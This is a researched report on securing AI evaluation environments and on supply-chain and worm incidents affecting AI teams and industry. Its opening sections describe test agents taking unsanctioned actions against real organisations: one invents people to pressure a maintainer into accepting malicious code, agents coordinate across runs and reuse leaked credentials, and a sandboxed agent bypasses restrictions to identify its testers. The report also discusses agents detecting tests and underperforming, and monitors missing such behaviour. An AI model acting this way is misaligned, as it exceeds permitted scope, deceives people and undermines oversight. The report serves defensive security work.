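AISI's standard practice in cyber tests was to give agents open internet access, so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. Staff also switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber work. In late July, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for hacking exercises, by running seven models on them 122 times in total. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations in 10 of those runs.

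Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, about a fifth, went beyond the test, but most of the actions came from a single agent's sustained attempt to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent invented people to press the project's maintainer into approving the code, and the maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the actions, but it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

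Agents in separate runs also found one another. One left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had created, and later agents accepted the offer. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public. OpenAI's own agents had used the shared package server similarly.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. This was far faster than OpenAI's responders had managed nine days earlier. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, and AISI was not monitoring the test itself as it ran. Tor traffic is unusual, so an agent that used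 only ordinary web traffic, which the test allowed, might have gone unnoticed for longer.

AISI stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox. The agents ran inside virtual machines, and none tried to break out or attack AISI's systems. In AISI's terms, host isolation was not breached, and AISI had chosen not to impose network isolation.

The task itself contributed to agents going out of bounds. Its instructions named the networks that agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but set no rules for using the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within the permitted scope. These runs resemble the impossible tasks in OpenAI's test, but AISI notes that agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI also acknowledges that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk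 with earlier models and did not reassess that risk quickly enough.

In August AISI promised several changes:

- fine-grained network controls on its cyber ranges, which it already used in all its other evaluations
- a specific justification for every grant of internet access, which would no longer be the default
- monitoring that can block an out-of-scope action while the test is running
- checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route

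On 1 October, nine weeks after the incident, AISI followed this with *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, an update on the security changes it had recently made to its evaluations and the work that remained.

### What an agent learned from inside a restricted sandbox

Cutting off internet access would have prevented what happened in July, but it doesn't stop an agent from learning about the people testing it. In April 2026, AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and asked it to find out as much as it could about how and why it had been deployed there. Staff began by blocking all outside network access except for internal relays, which the agent used to contact the language models it ran on.

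AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that a sandboxed agent worked out the institute's name, the full name of the employee running the test, the cloud provider and how AISI routes requests to models. One request to the model service returned more than a thousand names of models that AISI had customised, which the agent used to reconstruct an accurate history of the institute's research.

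Staff tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent kept finding other ways to learn the same facts. When they added another relay to hide AISI's addresses, the agent bypassed it and contacted outside services directly, so the restriction was evidently still incomplete. The leak of model names is more instructive because it came through the one connection the test required. That connection had to carry requests to a model, but it did not need to list AISI's other models.

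Such information helps an agent trying to attack its surroundings, and an agent with outside access might also reveal it in its requests. It can also spoil the test, because an agent that detects it is being tested may behave differently or deliberately underperform. Removing every identifying detail may not help, since AISI notes that an unnaturally empty environment also suggests a test.

### Would tests without the internet mislead?

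The main argument against full isolation is that it may make a model look less dangerous than it is. Real attackers use the internet to look up documentation, download tools and search for leaked passwords. A model that fails a test without internet access might succeed for a criminal who gives it access, so a developer relying on the test could release the model with too few safeguards. Irregular argues that scenarios without internet access are less realistic and so defeat the purpose of testing before release. Anthropic now forbids internet access by default but accepts that some evaluations may need it.

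However, testers could supply much of what an attacker takes from the internet. AISI opened the connection partly so that agents could download tools, but it could put a good selection of tools on a local disk instead. In Irregular's insider scenario, the target was inside the simulated network, at addresses the model already had, and the great majority of runs stayed inside that network. That test would probably have worked almost as well with the connection closed.

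Testers can record web pages in advance and serve the copies to the agent. This works for documentation, and it would also work for some of AISI's tests of how agents respond to hostile web content. But some material will be missing, as with an offline copy of packages, and a recording can't respond when the agent tries to open an account or submit code. Testers have to build simulated services for that.

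Simulations let testers study the behaviour that caused the worst of the July incident without exposing any real maintainer to it. In a study published on 28 September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Anthropic also built a simulated version of Mythos 5's test, in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

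In the same results, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the figures to the real world. Simulations are a better guide to what a model can do than to what it would choose to do when real people might suffer. This limitation matters less for the tests discussed here, which were mainly meant to measure skill.

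Testers can also grant internet access run by run, only to the few tests that need it, and stop any run that goes beyond what is permitted. This requires a monitor that can tell permitted attacks from forbidden ones. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents, but it tested them on cases it already knew about. Another of its monitors, which reviews a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. An allowlist of destinations isn't affected by a model's reasoning, but a single entry can let a lot through, as happened with OpenAI's package server.

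The dispute depends on how much internet access changes a model's score, but Irregular, AISI and Anthropic give no figure for this in their accounts of the incidents. The nearest evidence is AISI's finding that giving agents more computing power changes their measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve, which shows that test conditions can matter. Internet access could also inflate scores, because an agent that can search the web may find a published answer. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers could measure the effect of access by running the same tasks with live access, with recorded pages and with neither.

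For now, realism is a fair reason to give agents documents and tools, but not to let them send traffic to any internet address when the target runs in a neighboring virtual machine.

### Connections that outside testing requires

Even an otherwise sealed test at an outside firm needs one network connection, because the developer usually keeps the weights on its own computers and the evaluator's agent has to send each request to the model there. The evaluator also needs credentials, which in cyber tests give access to a version of the model with reduced safeguards. Someone who steals them might be able to use that version without having the weights.

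Evaluators often need more than this. Anthropic and OpenAI have given AISI non-public tools and details of how their safeguards work so that AISI can test them. An intruder at AISI could look for those as well.

A study by RUSI, a British defence research institute, drew on three workshops with 39 experts and found no standard procedures for revoking evaluators' access or monitoring its use. Evaluators may therefore keep their access indefinitely after they finish, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. In a separate case, a handful of people used information from a breach at a vendor, and what they knew of Anthropic's web addresses, to find and use Claude Mythos without permission, according to SC Media, which cited Bloomberg News. Anthropic said the breach had stayed within the vendor's environment and affected none of its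 own systems.

Developers also can see little of what happens on an evaluator's network. Anthropic had spent the spring tightening its own defences, for example by blocking all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. The company admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work overlooked evaluations, especially outside ones. The models that broke into other companies were running without their usual safeguards, on networks that Anthropic did not control and had not checked.

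A developer can need fewer connections if it has outsiders review its tests rather than repeat them. When OpenAI estimated the worst that somebody could do with its open-weight model gpt-oss, it asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks, because the tests were expensive to run again. Such a review requires no second test environment, but the assessors see only what the developer shows them and may miss a danger that the developer never thought to test for.

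### New rules for evaluators

Anthropic published the most specific rules on 31 August. They apply to every organisation that tests Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and the company says it follows them too. By default, a cyber evaluation runs in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection goes to the model, and the evaluator keeps the credentials for that connection outside the sandbox. Evaluators must verify this setup before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, and confirm that each task has a solution.

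Instructions to the model must state what it may attack and be phrased as orders. "You should not access the internet" is acceptable, but "You do not have internet access" is not, because a model that finds the claim is false may draw the wrong conclusion. A monitor must follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and stop any run that leaves the permitted scope. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop such runs.

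The rule on connections would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents, provided that somebody verified the setup each time. Irregular has gone further and cut off all internet access for the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them, according to one unnamed person who spoke to Semafor.

Rules for the whole industry are at an earlier stage. In an August letter about Meta's incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure. Irregular promised a white paper on running cyber evaluations safely, to which OpenAI agreed to contribute, but in mid-September Irregular was still describing its safer methods as work in progress. On 12 October AISI set out the technical practices it considers most urgent for AI developers and how it intends to develop them with industry. Anthropic's rules are already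 in force, but they do not bind evaluators that test only other developers' models.

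## Malicious packages and exposed servers in the software AI teams use

Claude Mythos 5's malicious package reached strangers' machines through PyPI, and criminals deliberately use the same route. They take over a package that many people install, add code that collects passwords and keys, and wait for users to update. Most don't target AI developers specifically, but AI teams install a lot of public software, often on machines that hold valuable credentials.

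### PyTorch's nightly builds, 2022

Researchers widely use the PyTorch library to train models, and its developers publish a test version every night. In the last week of 2022, people who installed that version on Linux also got malicious code. The nightly version needed a package called torchtriton, which the developers kept on their own server. Somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and the installer, which checked both places, gave priority to the one on PyPI. The malicious package stayed there for about five days and was downloaded more than 2,000 times.

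The impostor package copied SSH keys, which people use to log in to other machines, and other files from the user's home directory. It sent them out in DNS queries, the lookups that turn website names into network addresses, so a firewall that blocked only web traffic would not have stopped it. Keeping the package out required a rule in the installer or mirror that torchtriton could come only from PyTorch's server. The developers renamed their package and reserved the new name on PyPI.

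### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program send requests to many companies' AI models in one format. Teams also run it as a proxy, a server that stores the API keys for those models and forwards users' requests to them. A machine with LiteLLM installed is therefore likely to hold credentials that attackers want.

The attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system used to check its code for known flaws. On 19 March they changed Trivy's version labels to point to a malicious release, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), lists three mistakes that let the malicious release do damage. The build system did not require a specific, unchanging version of Trivy, ran every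 step in one shared environment, and kept long-lived publishing passwords in that environment, where Trivy could read them.

On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI. They did not change the source code on GitHub, so a user who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched for SSH keys, database passwords, cloud credentials and access tokens for Kubernetes, a system for managing groups of machines. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

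Version 1.82.8 also installed a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the malware ran even if no program used LiteLLM. A bug in that file made it launch a new Python process, which ran the file again, and so on until the machine ran out of memory. A user noticed, and his company was the first to tell PyPI, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). Without the bug, the malware would probably have gone unnoticed for longer.

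LiteLLM says the bad versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report: LiteLLM/Telnyx supply-chain attacks* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. About half of that time passed before anyone reported the malware, and the other half between the first report and the quarantine. PyPI's figure deserves more weight because PyPI hosts the packages and imposed the quarantine. LiteLLM also uses a much longer period than 40 minutes in its own advice, which tells anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that day to check for infection.

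The download counts also differ mainly because they cover different periods. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, cites Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, while PyPI reports more than 119,000 over its longer period. The rates are similar, at roughly 1,000 and 800 downloads a minute. Neither figure is the number of infected machines, since an automated build system may download the same package many times a day.

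The best-known victim is Mercor, a $10 billion startup that recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* quotes the company as saying it was one of thousands affected. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The attack may have exposed information about how these developers train their models, but Fortune said reports that the thieves had taken customers' datasets and project details were unconfirmed. If those reports are true, the developers lost secrets held on a supplier's network, which they could not have protected by isolating their own systems.

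In August Hudson Rock, a security company, linked a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Amazon's cloud business. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports this count. The count may overstate the number of companies broken into, because a domain could appear in the archive if a contractor's machine held a password for it.

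### Keeping the code out and keeping the secrets in

Pinning package versions would have kept the March malware out. A team that pins a package lists the exact version to install, so a new release has no effect until someone edits the list. A proper lock file also records a checksum, a short value computed from the package's contents, and the installer rejects any file that doesn't match. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made container, pinned its dependencies and was not infected. But PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of all LiteLLM installs took the latest version.

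Teams also have to pin the packages that their packages depend on. Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88 per cent of them allowed the malicious versions to be installed. A team could therefore have installed the malware with an agent framework without knowing that the framework used LiteLLM.

A package mirror would have helped only if it held back new versions. Blocking outbound traffic to unknown addresses would have stopped the stolen data from leaving, but the malware would still have run with access to everything on the machine. FutureSearch reports that the malware could also spread through Kubernetes clusters. The team would still have had to rebuild its machines. Even so, blocking outbound traffic is a large gain for an evaluation environment, because stolen data does much less harm if it can't leave.

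Installing less software is the simplest protection, and it helped LiteLLM in May. Attackers published a malicious version of the Python package from Mistral, a French AI developer, but LiteLLM contacts Mistral's service directly and had never installed the package. Installed software includes security tools such as Trivy, which LiteLLM added to make its releases safer and gave access to its publishing passwords.

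OpenAI had two similar incidents that spring. On 31 March, a week after the LiteLLM attack, an automated job that OpenAI used to sign its Mac applications downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a JavaScript library. The job had access to the certificate that proves an application comes from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the malware probably did not get the certificate, but the company replaced it anyway. OpenAI says the incident happened because the job specified code by a label that could later point to different code, instead of by an exact version, and because it had no minimum age for new packages.

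OpenAI then began rolling out a minimum package age across the company. In May, before the rollout was complete, a malicious package from another JavaScript project, TanStack, infected two employees' computers. The attackers took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories, some of which also held signing certificates. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the two computers lacked the new settings, which would have blocked the download. OpenAI says it found no sign in either case that attackers had reached customer data or production systems.

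### The second LiteLLM attack

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March, but attackers published another malicious version on 21 October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a key that somebody at LiteLLM had accidentally published in May. Staff noticed the mistake and decided to revoke the key, but nobody did. In October an attacker used it to get into an internal tool for running AI agents, and found a login token there that gave full control of LiteLLM's code on GitHub.

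The new process normally required approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Staff had relaxed that rule the same week to release fixes more often, letting any two engineers approve a release. The attacker used tokens stolen from two engineers. Jensen and Wang point out that someone with full control could have removed the rule anyway.

This attack defeated some precautions that had worked in March. LiteLLM's own system built and signed the bad version, so a user who checked the signature would have accepted it. Docker images with labels such as "latest" and "main-stable" also contained the malware for more than two and a half hours. A team that had pinned an earlier version by checksum would have been safe, because a checksum identifies the contents regardless of who published them.

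Stolen keys also need to be replaced quickly. About four and a half hours after the October malware sent its data out, researchers at Wiz, a security company, saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials and checking whether they gave access to AI models. Keys that expire within an hour would have been useless by then. Eric Paulsen of Coder, a software company, recommends such keys in Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026). But the November malware described there also requested new keys from cloud services. Short-lived keys help less if the infected machine has permission to request more.

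Even tools for isolating agents can carry malware. On 8 October researchers found a malicious version of the software that developers install to use Tensorlake, a service that runs AI agents in sandboxes. The sandboxes were sound. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) explains that the malware ran during installation, on developers' computers and build servers, where it looked for credentials. It could also erase a user's home directory if the user revoked a stolen GitHub token, so it is safer to disconnect the machine before revoking anything.

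### A three-hour attack and a seven-day wait

People usually catch these attacks quickly, which is a reason to wait before installing new versions. The table includes Telnyx, another Python package that attackers compromised in March after the Trivy breach. The times for Microsoft's package come from TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026).

| Malicious package | Time available |
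|---|---|
| torchtriton, December 2022 | about 5 days |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Telnyx, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI |
| Microsoft Agent Framework, November 2026 | 31 minutes, then a second version for about 8 minutes |

Waiting one day before installing new releases would have avoided every 2026 attack in the table. The three-day wait PyPI uses as its example would not have covered the whole torchtriton attack, but seven days would have. GMO Flatt Security, a Japanese company whose service holds back new packages for three days, says the October LiteLLM version harmed none of that service's users, according to ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026). This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but it is consistent with the times in the table. The table includes only attacks that somebody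 caught, and malware that did nothing for its first two weeks might outlast any of these waits.

Suppose attackers publish a malicious version of a package on PyPI at 09:00 on a Monday, and PyPI removes it at 12:00. One laboratory's mirror copies new versions immediately, and PyPI's removal doesn't delete the mirror's copy. If an administrator deletes that copy at 17:00, the laboratory's machines could have installed it for eight hours, five hours longer than machines that install directly from PyPI. A second laboratory's mirror waits seven days before copying new versions. PyPI removes the malicious version well before then, so the second laboratory's machines never get it.

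Now suppose the new version is genuine and fixes a serious flaw. The first laboratory can install it on Monday morning, but the second has to wait until the next Monday. Attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. If this takes them 24 hours, they have 144 hours to attack the second laboratory before it can install the fix.

LiteLLM's users faced this conflict. After the March attack, LiteLLM told them to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a later release. Dholakia and Jaffer's *Security Update* later disclosed a flaw in how versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 of the LiteLLM proxy check keys, which could let an attacker send commands to the proxy's database. Users who stayed on 1.82.6 avoided the malware but had the flaw.

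The 24 hours in the example may be generous. LiteLLM argues that AI agents can turn a published fix into "an immediate blueprint" for an attack. It has announced a private registry that will give some organisations fixes for the most severe flaws before it publishes them. This should help them, but everyone else will still have to choose whether to wait or install a fix as soon as it is public.

The usual compromise is to delay ordinary updates but let security fixes through. Dependabot and Renovate, which propose updates automatically, do this by default. Somebody should still examine the fix first, since attackers who control a project can describe their malware as an urgent fix. How long a fix can wait also depends on who can reach the program. A fix for a library on a machine with no incoming connections can probably wait a week, but one for a proxy open to the internet can't. In a hacking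 evaluation, the agent itself may attack the package mirror, so fixes for the mirror can't wait either.

### Ray clusters open to the internet

Waiting periods and checksums give no protection when the software is genuine but its owner has left it open to strangers. This happened with Ray, an open-source system that AI teams use to train models and process data. Ray runs Python programs across a cluster of machines. A user submits a job to one machine, which distributes the work to the others.

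Ray is designed to run whatever code its users submit, so its developers relied on network controls to limit who could use it. In the documentation, they told operators to run Ray only on a trusted network, and the interface for submitting jobs required no password. If an operator exposed that interface to the internet, anyone who found it could run commands on the cluster.

In 2023 security researchers reported Ray's lack of a login as a critical vulnerability. Anyscale, the company that leads Ray's development, disputed the label, saying the lack of a login was a long-standing design decision consistent with its advice on where to run Ray. It said it intended to add one later. Because of the dispute, many scanning tools did not warn operators about the problem.

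The Israeli company Oligo Security reported in March 2024 that attackers had been breaking into exposed clusters for at least seven months. They installed cryptocurrency miners, which are profitable on clusters full of expensive graphics processors. Some of the machines held database passwords and keys to AI services. Oligo found thousands of exposed servers. Anyscale then released a tool that checks whether a cluster's ports are open to the internet.

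In November 2025 Oligo described a second campaign, in which infected clusters searched for others and infected them. By then Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, though far fewer may have been infected. Around the same time, Ray's developers added an optional login token.

A firewall rule that blocked incoming connections would have prevented these infections, and so would a required password. Blocking only outbound traffic would have done less. The attackers would have earned little from mining, because a miner needs to contact the service that pays for its work, and they usually had to download the miner first. But they could still have stolen passwords, because Ray sends a job's output back to whoever submitted it, and a stateful firewall lets through replies to requests it has allowed in.

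Operators had ignored Anyscale's instructions, as the company said, but when a design depends entirely on the network for security, one wrong firewall setting can give an attacker full access. The number of exposed servers shows how often operators get that setting wrong. A network can also be unsafe without an internet connection. If a laboratory runs an agent evaluation on the same network as a Ray cluster that requires no login, the agent can submit jobs to the cluster, because Ray accepts them from anyone on the network.

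## Worms that reached nuclear plants and factories by accident

The owners of the infected Ray clusters had left them open to the internet. FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, had a firewall that blocked the port the Slammer worm used to spread. The worm still infected the company's Davis-Besse nuclear plant on 25 January 2003, because a contractor's line connected to FirstEnergy's network behind the firewall.

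Nobody had targeted Davis-Besse. Common malware has since turned up at a German nuclear plant, a Taiwanese chip maker and a Danish shipping company, each time by a different route.

### Slammer at Davis-Besse, 2003

The Slammer worm attacked machines running Microsoft SQL Server 2000, a database program. The NRC (2003), the US nuclear regulator, explains the worm in Information Notice 2003-14, a warning to plant operators. A flaw in the program let the worm run its own code on a server. The server then sent 376-byte packets to random internet addresses, and any vulnerable server that received one began doing the same. The worm never had to wait for a reply because the packets used UDP, which sends data without first opening a connection. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines.

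The plant's network connected to FirstEnergy's corporate network, which had a firewall that blocked outside packets addressed to Slammer's port. But a program that a consultant had supplied for one of FirstEnergy's servers used a T1 line, a dedicated telecommunications link, between the consultant's firm and FirstEnergy's corporate site. The line ended behind the firewall, so the firewall didn't filter its traffic. Slammer infected a server at the consultant's firm, crossed the T1 line to the corporate network and continued to the plant.

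FirstEnergy had received two warnings that could have prevented this. Microsoft had released a patch on 10 July 2002, more than six months earlier, but the plant's computer engineers didn't know about it. In February 2002, the NRC had issued a security order that alerted operators to outside connections that bypass network protections. *US warns nuke plants of worm threat* (Poulsen, 2003) reports that FirstEnergy's IT staff dealt with the order without telling the plant's computer engineers, who were responsible for the T1 line. Plant staff believed that a firewall protected their network (OODA Loop, 2003). There was a firewall, but they didn't realise that one connection bypassed it.

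The worm began to spread around half past midnight, Ohio time, and the plant's computers slowed down that morning. Slammer's traffic eventually overloaded the network so badly that the computers could no longer communicate. By 16:50 the plant had lost its Safety Parameter Display System, a computer display of critical plant functions, which was unavailable for 4 hours and 50 minutes. By 17:13 the plant process computer, which also helps operators monitor the plant, had failed too, and it was unavailable for 6 hours and 9 minutes. Slammer existed only in the server's memory, so staff could remove it by shutting the server down. They disconnected the server from the network and installed the patch before reconnecting it.

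The reactor was in no danger, partly because it happened to contain no fuel and had been shut down since February 2002, when workers found a hole of about 6 by 5 inches in the reactor head. The plant's design also helped. According to an NRC press release, regulations require safety-related systems to be isolated from other systems or to only send data to them. Send-only communication has much the same effect as an outward-pointing data diode. The two systems that failed gave operators information but did not control or protect the reactor, and an analog backup to the safety display kept working. The NRC acknowledged that the losses burdened the operators but did not consider the event significant.

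In a letter to the NRC's chairman, Democratic congressman Edward Markey (2003) warned that future worms "will not be polite enough to attack only defueled plants" and asked what would have happened at a running one. He also asked whether regulators had introduced the safety display because monitoring equipment failed during the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and if so, how losing the display could be irrelevant to safety. His objection is fair. At a running plant, the protection systems should still have worked, because the worm could not reach them. But if something else had gone wrong that afternoon, the operators would have had to diagnose it without two of their usual sources of information.

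FirstEnergy then installed a firewall between the corporate and plant networks and began filtering data entering the plant as strictly as data entering the company. A second firewall that closed the same port would have kept Slammer out of the plant even if nobody had discovered the T1 line. The company also required staff to document every external connection and gave plant engineers a process for reviewing and installing patches.

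Other operators waited seven months for the NRC's notice, whose recommendations were not mandatory. According to CBS News, the NRC blamed the delay on FirstEnergy, saying the company had only recently acknowledged the disruption. But Poulsen reports that a private industry advisory had circulated in March, and that a FirstEnergy official had sent the NRC a similarly worded email in April. Some operators may have seen the advisory, and the NRC seems to have had the information months before it published its warning.

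Slammer also disabled machines it never infected. *Blaster and the Great Blackout* (Schneier, 2003) describes emergency call terminals in Bellevue that weren't directly connected to the internet but used the same servers as the rest of the city. When Slammer brought those servers down, the terminals failed too. A firewall around the terminals alone would not have helped, because they needed the servers to work.

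### Old viruses at Gundremmingen, 2016

In 2016 the German utility RWE reported two widespread kinds of malware, Ramnit and Conficker, in the B unit of its Gundremmingen nuclear plant, which it said was isolated from the internet. The malware was on a computer system that RWE had retrofitted in 2008 with software for displaying data from the equipment that moves fuel rods. RWE also found malware on 18 removable drives, mostly USB sticks, in office computers kept separate from the plant's operating systems, according to *German nuclear plant infected with computer viruses, operator says*.

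The malware most likely entered the plant on the USB sticks. Trend Micro's *Malware Discovered in German Nuclear Power Plant* says that Ramnit commonly spreads on them, and that Conficker copies itself to removable drives and shared network folders. But ITPro's *German nuclear power plant finds malware on its systems* reports that nobody knew how the malware had got in. The sticks could have carried it into the plant, or an infected machine could have copied it onto the sticks.

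If the USB sticks were responsible, RWE could have been right about its network and still been infected, because staff who used the same sticks in the office and the plant would have carried files between the two. Conficker first appeared in 2008, so by 2016 an up-to-date antivirus scanner would have recognised it. Scanning every stick at the plant's entrance would probably have stopped it.

The lack of an internet connection probably limited the harm. Ramnit steals data and gives an attacker remote access to the infected machine, both of which require communication with the outside. Malware built to damage particular machinery, such as Stuxnet, can do so without that connection. RWE's spokesman also said that malware could not affect the systems controlling the nuclear process because they were analog. RWE saw no threat to the plant's operations but said it had strengthened its security.

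### A new machine at TSMC, 2018

At the chip maker TSMC, the malware arrived inside new factory equipment. On 3 August 2018 a virus spread through computer systems and production tools at several of its factories in Taiwan. Fortune (2018) reported that this was the first time a virus had shut down a TSMC facility. Two days later, TSMC (2018) said that staff had made a mistake while installing software for a new tool, and that the virus spread once they connected the tool to the company's network.

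TSMC's statement doesn't specify the mistake. Its annual report for 2018 adds that the equipment contained malicious software the company didn't know about, and that TSMC responded with an automated system that prevents the installation of unprotected tools. This suggests that staff had connected the machine without first scanning or protecting it, and that the check had depended on people remembering to do it.

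TSMC also concedes in its annual report that its firewall controls, which it had evidently expected to contain an infection, "did not effectively prevent" the software from spreading. A firewall at the edge of the company's network could not have helped, because the tool was already inside when it began infecting other machines. TSMC has since strengthened the controls between tools and between factories, so that one infected machine should do less damage.

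By the afternoon of 5 August TSMC had restored about 80 per cent of the affected tools, and it expected to finish the next day. It first estimated that the incident would cut third-quarter revenue by about 3 per cent, and said it was confident of making up the delayed shipments in the fourth quarter. The eventual loss was NT$2,596 million, or US$85 million, according to its annual report. TSMC said no confidential information was compromised.

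PCrisk's *TSMC Suffers WannaCry Attack* identifies the virus as WannaCry, the ransomware that had already disrupted organisations around the world. TSMC did not name the virus in its statement or in its annual report's account of the incident. If PCrisk is right, WannaCry stopped some of the most advanced factories fifteen months after its release, and this is another case of old malware that a scan could have caught.

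### NotPetya at Maersk, 2017

Investigators traced the most expensive of these infections, NotPetya, to a tampered update of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that businesses in Ukraine use. NotPetya made infected Windows computers unusable. The attackers apparently aimed at Ukraine, but multinational companies with offices there had the program too. On 27 June 2017 the malware spread through the network of Maersk, the Danish shipping company. Deloitte, which helped with the recovery, says the infection reached ports and offices in more than 120 countries and destroyed all of Maersk's Windows computing.

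Unlike the other operators, Maersk doesn't appear to have thought of its ports as isolated. Its terminals needed booking data from the rest of the company to know where each container went. The company's limited protection was at the outer edge of its network, which let in updates from trusted suppliers. NotPetya arrived in one of these, an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and then spread through the internal network to sites that had no need for that software.

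Maersk shut down more systems to stop the spread, and for a short time its shipping line couldn't accept new electronic bookings. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Petya Ransomware Cyber-Attack on Maersk* reports shutdowns or severe delays at some of the 17 affected terminals, including Rotterdam and Los Angeles. Some terminals had to find storage space for export containers because they couldn't look up the bookings. Workers kept goods moving with WhatsApp, Twitter and Post-it notes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations for 2 weeks* (2017).

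In August 2017 Maersk estimated its losses at $200 million to $300 million. In November it raised the lower figure to $250 million, according to *World's biggest shipping company counts cost of cyberattack* (2017). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Year in Review* cites losses of $300 million at FedEx, whose newly acquired delivery company, TNT Express, had been infected, and about $150 million at the food company Mondelez.

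Patching would not have kept the malware out, since it came in an update. Maersk could have limited the damage by dividing its network so that an infected accounting computer could not reach a port terminal. The terminals would still have lost their booking data when the central systems went down, but their own computers would have survived and could have resumed work sooner.

### How often malware reaches industrial computers

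Four incidents over fifteen years are too few to show how common such infections are. The largest regular count comes from Kaspersky ICS CERT, the industrial security team of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. In the third quarter of 2026, Kaspersky's software blocked malicious objects on 19.17 per cent of the industrial control computers in its sample, according to CNews' *«Лаборатория Касперского»: количество промышленных киберугроз в мире выросло сразу в шести секторах* (2026). The share was 22.71 per cent in the electricity industry and 14.9 per cent in oil and gas. CNews emphasises that the share rose in six of seven industries, but the overall figure barely changed from the previous quarter. Securelist's *Threat landscape for industrial automation systems. Q2 2026* puts that quarter's figure at 19.15 per cent, the lowest since 2022.

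The full second-quarter report, Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Threat landscape for industrial automation systems Q2 2026* (2026), gives the share of computers on which the software blocked a threat from each source:

| Source of the threat | Share of industrial computers |
|---|---|
| Internet | 7.61% |
| Email | 2.84% |
| Removable media | 0.24% |
| Shared network folders | 0.02% |

One computer can appear in several rows, so these four sources account for at most 10.71 per cent of the computers. At least another 8 per cent had a blocked threat that Kaspersky did not assign to any of them. The software blocked worms on 1.43 per cent of computers.

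These figures count attempts that failed. Evgeny Goncharov, who heads Kaspersky ICS CERT, argues that the right number for an industrial computer is zero, because any blocked object has already passed the plant's outer defences and reached the "last line of defence". This is reasonable for computers that were supposed to be isolated, but many in the sample weren't. Some met threats while browsing the internet or receiving email, so they had internet or email access. The sample also includes biometric systems, which had the highest share of any industry. IT-Online's *Rise in ransomware targeting ICS systems* (2026) notes that these systems typically have internet access and use email extensively. Kaspersky's total is therefore a better measure of how many industrial computers are connected than of how often isolation fails.

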